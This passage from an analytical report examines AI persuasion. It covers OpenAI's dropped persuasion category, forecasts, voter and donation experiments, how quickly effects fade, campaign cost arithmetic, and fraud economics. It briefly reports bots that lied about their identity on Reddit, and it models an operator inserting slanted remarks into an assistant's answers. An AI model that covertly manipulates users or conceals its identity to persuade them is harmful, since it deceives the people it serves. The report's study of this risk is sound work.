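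GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had reached only the 38th percentile. In a December 2024 report on its reasoning model o1, OpenAI (2024) placed GPT-4o, o1 and two related models between about the 80th and 90th percentiles. It saw no clear superhuman performance, which it defined as a score above the 95th percentile. OpenAI rated o1 Medium on persuasion, the same as the preview version, because the model did not outperform top human writers.

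These scores are evidence that the models wrote better arguments than most people who post on the forum. They are much weaker evidence that the models can change minds, because the evaluators judged how persuasive a reply seemed and did not report whether their own views changed. The scores also cover only single written replies, so they largely do not measure the advantage AI gets from speed and volume in live conversation.

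Noise in the ratings also makes it harder to reach the top of the scale. Suppose a model's replies are always better than 99% of human replies. With perfectly consistent evaluators, it would win 99% of comparisons. But if each rating contains random error as large as the real spread in quality between human replies, and both quality and error follow a bell curve, it would win only about 91%. That is below OpenAI's threshold for superhuman performance. A model that scores in the 80s could therefore be better than its score suggests.

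This threshold for "superhuman" is low, however, because a model that beat 95% of Reddit replies would be a very good amateur debater. Within a year, OpenAI used the word both for that level of skill and for a very different one, the ability to turn almost anyone against their own interests.

Anyone forecasting when OpenAI would report High faced the same difficulty. The framework's standard was the country-wide change agent, but the o1 report compared the model with top human writers. A slightly better model might have met the top-writer standard in 2025. It might have taken many more years for a model to meet the change-agent standard, or OpenAI might never have found a way to test for it.

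### What forecasters expected

In late 2024, the website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would by then have reported a system with a "pre-mitigation score of High or higher on Persuasion". Epoch AI later reported that the median forecast was 40%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) says that 421 people answered the survey as a whole, but every question was optional, so far fewer may have answered this one.

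The forecasting site Metaculus posted the same question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), and a student group at Harvard ran its own copy on the site. The ranges in the table cover the middle half of the individual forecasts.

| Who was forecasting | When | How many | Median chance of "High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 | 421 in the whole survey | 40% |
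| Metaculus users | Late January 2025 | 8 | 40% (30–52%) |
| Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, on Metaculus | 9 to 17 February 2025 | 10 | 41% (27.5–80%) |
| Metaculus users | Late February 2025 | 11 | 52% (50–60%) |

The rise from 40% to 52% on Metaculus may mean nothing, even though it looks like a response to news. The groups are so small that three newcomers with high estimates could have produced all of it without anyone changing their mind. The wide range among the Harvard students is more informative. A student who gave 27.5% and one who gave 80% may have agreed entirely about how persuasive the next models would be but disagreed about what OpenAI would rate as High.

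Three medians close to 40% shouldn't count as three independent confirmations. The organisers had recruited the survey's respondents mostly through X and a newsletter about AI, and the Metaculus forecasters had quite likely read much the same things. Epoch AI describes the respondents as fairly junior. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. One might expect people with those views to give high probabilities to dangerous capabilities. Their median was still below 50%, which suggests that they saw High as a demanding level or doubted that OpenAI would report it.

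### OpenAI drops the category

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its framework that no longer tracked persuasion. The new version tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would no longer assess before release whether its models could persuade or manipulate people.

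OpenAI said it would deal with these risks outside the framework, through the Model Spec (its written rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. In that statement, OpenAI didn't explain why persuasion no longer belonged in the framework.

A safety researcher at another organisation told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that the change was reasonable, because manipulation is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. It is hard to relate a Reddit percentile to a country-wide change agent, which supports the point about evaluation.

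Critics thought the timing was bad. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given "the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution argued that the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems seemed close to posing them.

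Bogen was concerned about a general pattern, and OpenAI's published scores don't show that persuasion was an example, since the company gave o1 and its preview version the same rating. Other evidence fits her concern better. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o dates from March 2025, so OpenAI stopped scoring persuasion within weeks of making an unusually large gain in it. There is no public evidence that the company knew this at the time, and the study that measured the gain wasn't published until July. It is quite possible that OpenAI dropped the category because nobody could measure persuasion well, and that it missed a real change for the same reason.

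The replacement also gives forecasters less evidence. Investigations of misuse reveal only the attempts that OpenAI caught. They don't produce a score for each new model, so they can't show whether the underlying ability is rising.

### A question without an answer

In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the persuasion question would resolve as ambiguous. When Epoch AI published the results, it recorded the outcome as "N/A (Category removed)".

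The question asked whether OpenAI would have reported a High score by 31 December 2025. OpenAI had not, so the literal answer was no. The organisers presumably thought it unfair to score forecasters on a change to the framework when they had been trying to predict a capability. That is defensible, but it affects what the 40% forecast meant.

Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance that the category survives the year and, if it does, a 50% chance of a High score. The right forecast is 40% (0.8 × 0.5) if removal of the category counts as "no", but 50% if removal cancels the question, because then only the cases in which the category survives count. A reader who sees only "40%" can't tell which rule the forecaster had in mind.

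OpenAI's other three categories make a useful comparison, because those questions did get answers.

| Question about OpenAI's ratings | Median chance of "yes" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity reaches Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy reaches Medium | 65% | Yes |
| CBRN reaches High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion reaches High | 40% | No result |

Two of the other questions asked about a step from Low to Medium, which is much smaller than the step from Medium to High, so their outcomes don't show that persuasion would have reached High as well. The closest parallel is CBRN, where forecasters also had to judge a step from Medium to High and were too cautious. But a High rating for CBRN required a model to give meaningful help to someone with basic training, which experiments can measure. Nobody has designed a similar experiment for persuasion on the scale of a whole country.

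A forecasting question can still be resolved after the framework it refers to changes. Binksmith and colleagues had expected the CBRN question to be ambiguous too, because OpenAI's new framework tracked the risk differently. But the new framework still had a High level for biological and chemical capabilities, and the organisers eventually resolved the question as "yes". It had no successor to the persuasion category that they could use in the same way.

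Forecasters' scores for the year therefore don't measure how well they forecast persuasion. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of AI progress, came third in the survey. In a review first published on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she "did fine" on the questions about OpenAI's framework, but only three of the four had an outcome to compare with her predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, but these rankings don't measure skill at forecasting persuasion either.

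In the rest of the survey, the median respondent made good forecasts for benchmarks with a clear score and a recent trend, predicting a best result of 40% on a test of very hard mathematics where the actual best was 40.7%. Respondents did much worse at forecasting the wider effects of AI. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. Persuasion has no standard benchmark that developers report for each model, so it is probably harder to forecast than benchmark scores.

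### When a company decides the outcome

For the persuasion question to resolve as "yes", a model had to become persuasive enough, and OpenAI had to run a test that could detect this, rate the result as High and publish it. OpenAI also had to keep the category until then. Only the first condition is about what AI can do, so a forecaster could have been right about the technology and still have got the answer wrong.

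OpenAI also had a stake in the result, because under the 2023 rules it could not release a model that still scored High after safeguards. That gave it a reason to rate borderline evidence as Medium, although a wish to seem careful might have pushed it towards High. Epoch AI suspects that respondents overestimated OpenAI's reluctance to report growing risks in other areas. Few people seem to have considered that the company might stop reporting altogether.

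Question writers can reduce this problem by adding a fallback. The persuasion question could have specified that, if OpenAI dropped the category, three named researchers would judge the published evidence against the old definition of High. They might have found the definition too vague to apply, but forecasters would still have learned something about the threshold. A question could also depend on an experiment by outsiders, such as one comparing AI systems with professional persuaders, but someone would have to pay for the experiment and finish it before the deadline, which might not happen.

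### DeepMind's level and the European code

In September 2025, Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI by adding a level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. The level describes a model that someone could use to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale.

The company uses early-warning tests to look for such a model. The tests are meant to trigger an alert while a model is still below the level, so an alert is in effect a short-range forecast that the model might reach the level before the next round of testing. The company's human experiments with Gemini, described earlier, provide this kind of early-warning evidence.

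An early warning works only if the gap between the alert and the capability level it warns about is larger than the improvement from one round of tests to the next. In cybersecurity, testers can estimate that gap by giving a model increasingly hard tasks. For manipulation, nobody has observed a model at that level or knows what odds ratio in an experiment with imaginary investments would correspond to severe harm in a real country. Models can also improve in large steps, as GPT-4o did. An alert would be a good reason to examine a model more closely, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the level is several years away.

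A forecast about DeepMind's level would have the same weakness that spoiled the OpenAI question, because the company writes the definition, runs the tests and can revise both. Regulation may make it harder for companies to stop assessing manipulation altogether. Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that some members of the European Parliament were worried that a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. The final code, published that July, requires developers who sign it to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but leaves them considerable freedom to choose their tests and thresholds.

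### Forecasts still open in 2026

The more careful forecasting projects since then have paid little attention to persuasion. The AI Futures Project says its 2026 survey covers benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion. Cotra's published predictions for 2026 include one about whether AI will be able to organise a child's birthday party, but none about persuasion. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. The main findings from its late 2025 round, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, concern AI research, hiring, company valuations and data centres.

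AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* includes two live forecasts. It collects predictions from Metaculus and from Manifold, where people bet play money. In the version of 26 June 2026, "AI achieves superhuman persuasion capabilities" had a probability of 85%. The timeline doesn't print the deadline next to the forecast, but the forecast's position in the list puts it at the end of a year between 2032 and 2034.

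The 85% is hard to interpret because the timeline doesn't give the resolution criteria. If expert-level persuasion in text were enough, the expert study published eleven days earlier would already have settled the question, and the probability should have been close to 100%. The forecasters may have a stricter threshold in mind, may doubt that whoever judges the question will accept laboratory results, or may not have read the study. The figure therefore doesn't mean that superhuman persuasion is still several years away by every definition.

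The same timeline gives a 68% chance that artificial general intelligence will arrive before 2035. The two numbers fit Altman's view that persuasion comes first, but they support it only mildly, because different people may have answered the two questions and human-level general intelligence is an easier target than the superhuman kind he was writing about.

The other unresolved forecast gives a 79% chance that AI propaganda will significantly influence the November 2028 US presidential election. Proving this would require evidence that enough people voted differently, or stayed at home, because of the propaganda, and such evidence is rare even for ordinary campaign advertising. Whoever resolves the question will more likely rely on news coverage and official reports, so the 79% may largely be a forecast of what people will say about the election afterwards.

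## When does a laboratory effect become useful in practice?

In an experiment, everyone in the treated group talks to the AI because the researchers pay them to. An operator outside the laboratory has to find people, get them to reply, and change their minds for long enough to matter, and do all this more cheaply than existing methods do. For a campaign that contacts strangers about politics, these obstacles can shrink an effect of 13 percentage points to a small fraction of one point. They matter much less to a fraudster, who needs only a few payments, or to whoever controls a chatbot that people already consult every day.

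### Experiments on voters

The experiments closest to real campaigning took place before three national elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes the study, which appeared in *Nature* in December 2025. David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned people to chat with an AI model promoting one of the leading candidates, then measured how their opinions and voting intentions changed. The participants knew they were talking to an AI.

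More than 2,300 Americans took part in an experiment on chatbot persuasion about two months before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025 moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans may have had firmer opinions because both candidates were so famous, but the experiments didn't test this explanation.

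Some people also changed how they said they would vote. In an article carried by the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, Rand puts the share at roughly one in ten in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States, but warns that stated intentions are not the same as actual votes. If the change in a control group was not subtracted from these shares, they slightly overstate the chatbots' effect. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the political scientist Lisa Argyle gives a reason why most Americans kept their choice: the chatbot makes people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate.

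Waldron reports that the 3.9-point shift was roughly four times as large as the effect of traditional advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. That implies an advertisement had an effect of about one point, so the pro-Trump chatbot was only about one and a half times as effective as an advertisement. The comparison is across different elections and participants, which makes it weaker than Chen and colleagues' side-by-side test of chatbots and a campaign video.

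The comparison leaves out how much of a person's attention each method uses, which matters to a campaign. The American conversations lasted about six minutes, so the pro-Harris chatbot gained about 0.65 points per minute. An advertisement that gains one point in 30 seconds (an assumed length) gains two points per minute. A campaign can also buy those 30 seconds before a video people already want to watch, but it can't buy six minutes of typing from an unwilling voter. The advertisement may therefore still be better value when most voters are unwilling to talk, even though the chatbot is better with those who are willing.

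### How long does it last?

Most of the effect disappeared within a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the 2025 British experiments again after one month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. (Rand told Vanguard that it was "around half", but the preprint gives the lower figures.) In the American voter experiment, about a third remained after a month, which would reduce the pro-Harris chatbot's gain to about 1.3 points.

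The 2026 expert study has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the people who had discussed British policies to rate the policies again, five to ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 did so. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 pp larger (0.5 to 2.4).

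The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, and about three in ten participants didn't return. But people who had talked to AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, so the comparison between the two groups is fairly trustworthy. A difference that lasts for months is also hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers.

Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable lasting effect on donations. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to give to Save the Children. The difference between the AI and canvasser groups was 1.4 percentage points of the bonus (−2.2 to 5.0), compared with 14.7 at the time of the conversations. A small lasting advantage is still possible, but the interval excludes one much larger than a third of the original.

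Persuasive effects seem to fade fastest at the start. If an effect kept 39% of its strength every month, a 12.9-point effect would shrink to about 0.001 points after ten months, but the 2026 study still found an effect of nearly two points. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different experiments, but it suggests that a minority of people change their minds for good while the rest return to their earlier views within weeks.

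The effects of persuasion may last longer on some subjects than on others. According to Linch, conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% in a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, and the reduction was still present two months later. Learning that a theory's main piece of evidence is false gives someone a reason to stay persuaded. Persuasion about a tax policy may fade sooner, because someone who hears a good case for the policy will probably hear the case against it too.

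How much it matters that the effect fades depends on when the operator needs it. A campaign can hold its conversations in the last week before a vote and keep most of the gain. A government that wants to weaken support for a foreign alliance over several years has to keep talking to people. A fraudster needs the victim to stay persuaded only until the money arrives.

### One million people

Suppose that a campaign contacts one million people and that 1% of them hold a full conversation with its AI. The 1% is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, and a real campaign could do much better or worse. If the conversations work as well as those in the 2026 study, the average shift over everyone contacted is

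0.01 × 12.9 = 0.129 pp at once, and 0.01 × 1.9 = 0.019 pp five to ten months later.

Suppose a campaign has an audience of a million people, and 1% of them talk to its AI. Those 10,000 people are persuaded as much as the participants in the experiment were, but the other 990,000 are unaffected. Doubling the share who talk to 2% would gain the campaign as much as doubling the AI's persuasiveness. At the rate of about one point a year implied by the trend in computing power, doubling its persuasiveness would take more than a decade.

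To turn the shift into votes, suppose everyone contacted supports the other candidate and intends to vote. If one in 25 of the people who talk changes sides, as in the American experiment, the campaign gains 400 voters. If one in ten does, it gains 1,000. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 800 to 2,000 votes, or 0.08 to 0.2 percentage points in an election with a million votes. A change of that size could probably only decide a very close election.

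The calculation assumes that people who answer a campaign's message are as persuadable as people who volunteer for a paid survey. Experiments on paid participants cannot settle whether this is true. People who answer could be less persuadable, since someone who wants to argue about politics with a stranger may already have made up their mind, or more persuadable, if they reply because they are undecided and want information.

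Simon regards getting people's attention as the main obstacle and persuading them as the "easy" part. Rand also calls getting people to engage with a chatbot "a high bar to clear". Hackenburg and colleagues agree that the conditions of their study, in which a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce without payment. They add that pieces of online content differ far more in how much exposure they get than in how persuasive they are, so reaching people can matter more than persuasiveness.

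Holding people's attention may be easier than getting it. Participants in the 2025 experiments could leave with their full fee after two exchanges, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. They had set aside time to take surveys, unlike someone who receives a text message on a bus. Still, many people evidently don't mind arguing with a chatbot once they have begun.

An operator who can't start conversations can send a written message instead. The 200-word messages in the 2025 experiments had about 70% of the effect of a conversation with the same model. Conversations therefore have a larger total effect only if more than about seven people will talk for every ten who would read the message. If 5% of people read the message and only 1% talk, the message has about three and a half times the total effect. AI has its clearest lead over people in conversation, but an operator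 may be able to change more minds by using AI to write messages.

Platforms can also block an operator from reaching people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that authentication and verification systems protect many of the places where an AI could reach its targets, and they expect this protection to increase. They also consider whether people will dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated. Research so far gives little reason to expect this, since labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. Labels might still discourage people from starting a conversation with an AI.

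### What does a persuaded voter cost?

Simon cites an estimate from Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter costs a campaign $48 to $75 with AI, against $100 without it, a saving of between a quarter and a half. This is useful, but much smaller than one might expect when software that costs almost nothing to run replaces canvassers, because reaching voters costs about the same whoever writes the messages, and cheaper computing can't reduce that cost.

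The million-person example gives a similar answer. If each contact costs 5 cents, which is another assumption, the campaign spends $50,000. With 400 voters persuaded, that is $125 each, and with 1,000 it is $50. In general,

cost per persuaded voter = cost per contact ÷ (share who talk × share of those who switch).

If one person in a thousand talks to the AI instead of one in a hundred, the cost rises tenfold, to between $500 and $1,250, which makes AI much more expensive than traditional campaigning. Any claim that AI persuasion is cheap therefore depends on the response rate, which someone has to measure in the field.

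Computing adds to the cost, and there are only guesses about by how much. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in a piece Investor.bg published in Bulgarian as *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, thinks a moderately funded campaign could probably run persuasive chatbots for a few weeks on about $50,000 of computing. She also expects such a campaign to struggle to get voters to talk to a bot at length.

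Campaigns have money to spend if the method works. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that $1.9 billion was spent on online political advertising in the 2024 American election cycle. They argue that cheap chatbots will help campaigns with few resources, because personal conversation once required large budgets and staff. They are right that chatbots reduce the need for staff, but if attention is the scarce resource, a richer campaign will still outbid a small one for it and can buy the same chatbot.

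The donation experiment allows a similar calculation for a charity. People who talked to the AI gave on average 21.3 pence more than the control group, so a charity would lose money if it spent more than that on finding each person and running the model. If 1% of the people contacted hold a conversation, the charity could spend about a fifth of a penny per contact before losing money. Larger donations would raise this limit in proportion. The charity also can't count on the conversation to bring in later gifts, given the follow-up result.

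### Competing messages

Participants in these experiments heard only one side, whereas in an election the other side replies and can use the same models. If both campaigns reach equally many of each other's supporters with equally good systems, most of the effect cancels out. Both may still feel obliged to pay for the technology, because a campaign without it would be at a disadvantage. The technology would then be useful in practice to each campaign but make little difference to who wins.

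An AI conversation may also replace other persuasion. If a campaign's canvassers would otherwise have talked to the same people, the gain from switching to AI is the difference between the two effects. In the 2026 follow-up sample, this was 12.9 − 7.3 = 5.6 pp immediately and 1.5 pp months later. Averaged over the million people in the example, the initial advantage is 0.056 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues say that estimating AI persuasion's effect on society requires finding out how often it displaces other persuasion.

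Competition is weakest in contests that get little attention. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for the board of a Denver-area transit district. Chatbots seemed unable to answer questions about the race, so he created profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information website, to give chatbots a record of it. A voter who knows nothing about the candidates may accept whatever a chatbot says, and no advertisements will contradict it. The experiments in Canada and Poland found large effects even in national elections, so the effect in an obscure race could be larger than any they measured.

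### If people already talk to the system

The million-person calculation changes substantially if the operator doesn't have to find anyone. According to Olson's column, about 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. Suppose half of the one million people already talk to the same assistant every day, and whoever controls it makes it argue for a policy once with each of them. The table compares this with the campaign that contacts strangers.

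| Share who have the conversation | Average shift at once (pp) | Average shift 5–10 months later (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (strangers contacted by a campaign) | 0.129 | 0.019 |
| 10% | 1.29 | 0.19 |
| 50% (existing daily users) | 6.45 | 0.95 |

The last row is probably unrealistic, because users would notice if their assistant suddenly lectured them for 14 minutes about hospital funding. A subtler operator might slip a remark into an answer about something else. Suppose that this has only a tenth of the effect, or 1.29 pp for each person, and that the assistant does it once a month. If 39% of the effect survives each month and the effects add up, the shift among users settles at

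1.29 × (1 + 0.39 + 0.39² + …) = 1.29 ÷ (1 − 0.39) ≈ 2.1 pp

just after each remark, and falls to about 0.8 pp before the next. Over the whole million, half of whom don't use the assistant, the average moves between about 1.1 and 0.4 pp. Even the lower figure is about 20 times what remains of the campaign's effect after several months.

This calculation assumes that a passing remark has some effect and that repeated effects add up. Neither assumption has been tested, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the second as a question for future research. People might also get used to the remarks or come to distrust the assistant. But the calculation shows why results that look harmless for a campaign may not be harmless for a widely used product, where repetition makes up for the fading of each effect and users are already paying attention.

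Few operators can alter a chatbot like ChatGPT. Olson notes that outsiders can't simply change it, although they can put a similar model on their own website. The developer can change it, and perhaps a government with power over the developer can too. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that if rival campaigns all have access to the best models, influence could pass to the companies that decide which positions their models can be used to promote.

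Outsiders can try to influence what the assistant reads. Marketplace reports that political consultants now help candidates improve their websites for AI and appear on sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, which chatbots draw on. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, an organisation that supports liberal-leaning candidates, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over chatbots' answers to voters about them. Haines isn't a neutral judge, because he leads the team that built a tool for tracking those answers. His example concerns whether a chatbot has any information about a race, so it isn't evidence that candidates can make a chatbot argue their case.

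### Two readings of the field evidence

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, and Karthik Tadepalli both see a gap between experimental results and real-world effects. Linch would expect AI persuasion to have more reach and more visible effects if it were at or above the level of professionals. He gives his overall impression of those real-world effects more weight than the experiments, which is a large part of why he ranks current AI below the median professional. Tadepalli likewise treats the lack of visible results as evidence that the technology works less well than the experiments suggest.

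The less likely people would be to notice an effect, the less this absence of public signs should lower anyone's estimate. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that AI persuasion is already practically useful. They think there would be a 60% chance of clear public signs by now if it were useful, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it weren't. Seeing no signs lowers their probability to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.95), or about 30%. If they instead put the chance of seeing signs of a useful technology at 20%, their probability falls only to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.95), or about 46%. Optimists and pessimists disagree about the field evidence largely because they disagree about how likely a useful technology would be to produce clear public signs by now.

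The chance of noticing manipulation is probably low, at least for moderate effects. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out that only the user sees a private conversation with a chatbot, so journalists and watchdogs can't scrutinise it as they would an advertisement. A company that runs a model can inspect its own logs, but if an operator runs a model on its own computers, nobody else has the logs.

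Surveys wouldn't reveal the effect either, even if a campaign like the one in the example worked exactly as the experiments predict. Researchers would need nearly 600,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.129 percentage points when ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points.

Poor detection explains why nobody has seen small effects much better than it explains why nobody has seen large ones. A system that moved the average voter by several points would show up in polls and election results, even if analysts at first attributed the change to something else. People who worry about AI taking over politics don't have in mind an effect that no survey can find. Tadepalli's argument is strong evidence against such a large effect, but weak evidence against the discount on campaigning that Chen and colleagues estimated.

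Slow adoption may be another reason why the absence of large effects up to 2026 is only weak evidence about 2028. The strongest experimental results date from 2026, and campaigns mostly change their methods between elections. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations, including a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election from a firm called Convos and Anthropic's threat report of September 2026. But Marketplace's account of candidates asking consultants how chatbots describe them suggests that many campaigns are still at an early stage of adopting AI.

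Reports that AI was used in an influence operation don't establish that the operation persuaded anyone. A developer's threat report can show that the operation existed, what its operators asked the model to write and how many accounts they ran. To show persuasion, investigators would need to compare people the operation reached with similar people it didn't reach. Operators who know whether it worked have little reason to publish the result. They may post large amounts of AI-written text because it works, or only because it costs little to produce.

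Linch has one piece of field evidence that favours AI, the covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView. Raters hired by OpenAI had put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, whereas the Zurich researchers' accounts reached the 98th with live users. Linch takes the gap as a sign that ordinary experiments underestimate AI. He finds the covert test more realistic because the bots lied about who they were, as real manipulators would. That is a fair point about realism, but the gap is weak evidence of underestimation because the OpenAI percentile is based on evaluators' ratings and the Reddit one on deltas from posters.

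Poor detection would weaken Simon's argument less than Tadepalli's, because Simon's depends on people's unwillingness to give their time to a stranger's chatbot rather than on what anyone has noticed. Better models won't necessarily change that unwillingness. The argument is much less convincing for assistants that people choose to consult.

### When one success is enough

Fraud can be profitable even when very few people respond, and AI can make more of it profitable just by costing less than the people it replaces.

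Suppose, for illustration, that a fraud ring pays its typists $3 an hour, that a conversation takes 14 minutes, and that one conversation in 200 ends with a payment of $100. The average conversation brings in 50 cents and costs 70 cents in wages, so the ring loses 20 cents. If an AI holds the same conversation for 5 cents with the same success rate, the ring makes 45 cents. It can then profit from approaching people who were previously too poor or too sceptical to be worth a fraudster's time. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly describe the limited supply of human workers as a historical bottleneck for scams and disinformation, which AI could help to remove.

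The other obstacles matter less for fraud too, since the effect has to last only until the payment arrives. Fading matters more in some frauds that depend on weeks of growing trust, but the operator can renew the effect with a message every day. Platforms that verify accounts and banks that delay suspicious transfers probably limit fraud more than any lack of persuasive skill does.

Fraud also has a measurable outcome, the money victims lose. But we can't tell from total losses how much AI contributed. Victims often don't know whether a person or a machine wrote to them, and losses can rise because criminals contact more people or because a new payment system makes theft easier. Records from a fraud ring that used both typists and AI on similar targets would be better evidence. If police seized such records, they could compare the payments and the cost per conversation for each method, as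 the fraudsters would when deciding whether to keep their typists.

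## Could persuasive ability rise far above the human level, and how soon?

The trend line from the 2025 experiments can't support a forecast much beyond 2030, so medium-term forecasts rest on arguments about human psychology and AI research. Those arguments suggest that single conversations will become somewhat more persuasive, but probably not overwhelmingly so. AI systems' total influence could grow much more, because people may consult them more often, trust them more and get more of their information through them. Nobody has demonstrated anything close to far-superhuman persuasion. The dates people give for it depend mostly on when they expect AI to automate AI research.

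### Why the ceiling might be low

If evolution made people good at persuading one another, it should also have made them good at resisting persuasion, because anyone who believed whatever they heard would have been easy to exploit. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has argued that people are vigilant rather than gullible. In his account, they compare a claim with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker has been competent and honest before, and weigh the reasons given. He also points to the poor record of propaganda and political campaigns at persuading people who weren't already inclined to change their minds.

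Vigilant people still change their minds when a trusted source gives them good reasons, so vigilance is a weaker limit on persuasion than it may seem. An AI system that has given someone sound advice for years, and can produce evidence on any subject, would pass most of the checks Mercier describes. His argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that AI could control people's minds than to doubt that it could persuade them by supplying information.

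Sceptics also compare persuasion with games. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so extra intelligence brings no advantage, whereas computers now play chess far better than any human. Skill seems to help most where the rules are fixed and success is easy to measure. Persuasion depends on the listener's mood, their friends' opinions and the day's news, so a brilliant persuader may do only slightly better than a good one.

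The human record seems to fit this account. Celebrated politicians mostly rose to power once, in circumstances that suited them. Hypnotists need willing subjects, and cult leaders rely on isolation and group pressure as well as words. In the 2026 expert study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the best individual persuader had only about twice the effect of the average random layperson, which is a narrow range for a skill that some people practise all their lives. (The researchers' method of estimating individual effects makes the range look somewhat narrower than it is.)

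But skill still affects outcomes when noise makes it hard to detect. Suppose a better strategist raises a candidate's chance of winning an election from 50% to 55%. Nobody could detect this from ten elections, yet if a system gave candidates in 1,000 elections the same advantage, about 50 more of them would win. A human politician gets only a handful of attempts, so the absence of a repeat winner is weak evidence about what a system could achieve with thousands. Noise is a much more serious obstacle for an AI system that needs one particular person to agree on one particular day.

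In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues cite theories of communication that imply "hard psychological limits to human persuadability", but they don't estimate where those limits are. If people start at 50 on average on the 0 to 100 scale, the largest possible effect is 50 percentage points. The best combination of methods in that study reached 15.9, so the scale leaves room for only about a threefold improvement. Persuasion far above the human level would have to appear as similar shifts on much harder matters, such as religion, or as shifts that last for years. The 2026 study adds that existing attitudes and limited attention have always made lasting change difficult on a large scale, and that AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle.

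AI's current advantage may also have little room left to grow. AI outperformed experts by writing quickly and at length, but a typical 294-word reply already takes more than a minute to read at an average 240 words a minute, so writing even faster would not help. A more persuasive system would have to choose better things to say, and the evidence so far doesn't show that AI does this better than the best people. When it had to write at the speed and length of coached debaters, it only tied with them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasive AI, raised the possibility that language models might not improve on the most persuasive messages people can write, and that possibility remains open for individual messages.

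### Where better conversations could come from

The best reason to expect improvement is that developers have hardly tried to make models more persuasive. Language models learn about people mostly from text and get very little practice at trying to change someone's mind and finding out whether it worked. When researchers used people's responses to select replies, weak open models became noticeably more persuasive. A company that trained a leading model this way, with far more data, might find gains that nobody has looked for.

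Long relationships could also make AI more persuasive. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) expected increasingly humanlike systems to gain persuasive power by forming ongoing relationships with their users. An assistant with a long memory could learn when someone is too tired to argue. This is plausible, but the existing evidence gives it little support. Personalisation based on a short profile added under half a point, and in the quiz experiment Claude became less persuasive with each further question. That decline was clear only where Claude was arguing for wrong answers, so an assistant that is almost always right might keep a person's trust and mislead them only when it matters. No experiment has tested this over months.

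Voice and video would probably add little to an AI's persuasive ability, since video gives human persuaders only a slight advantage over text. They might matter more in a long relationship, where a familiar voice could strengthen attachment, but that is a guess.

### More influence without better conversations

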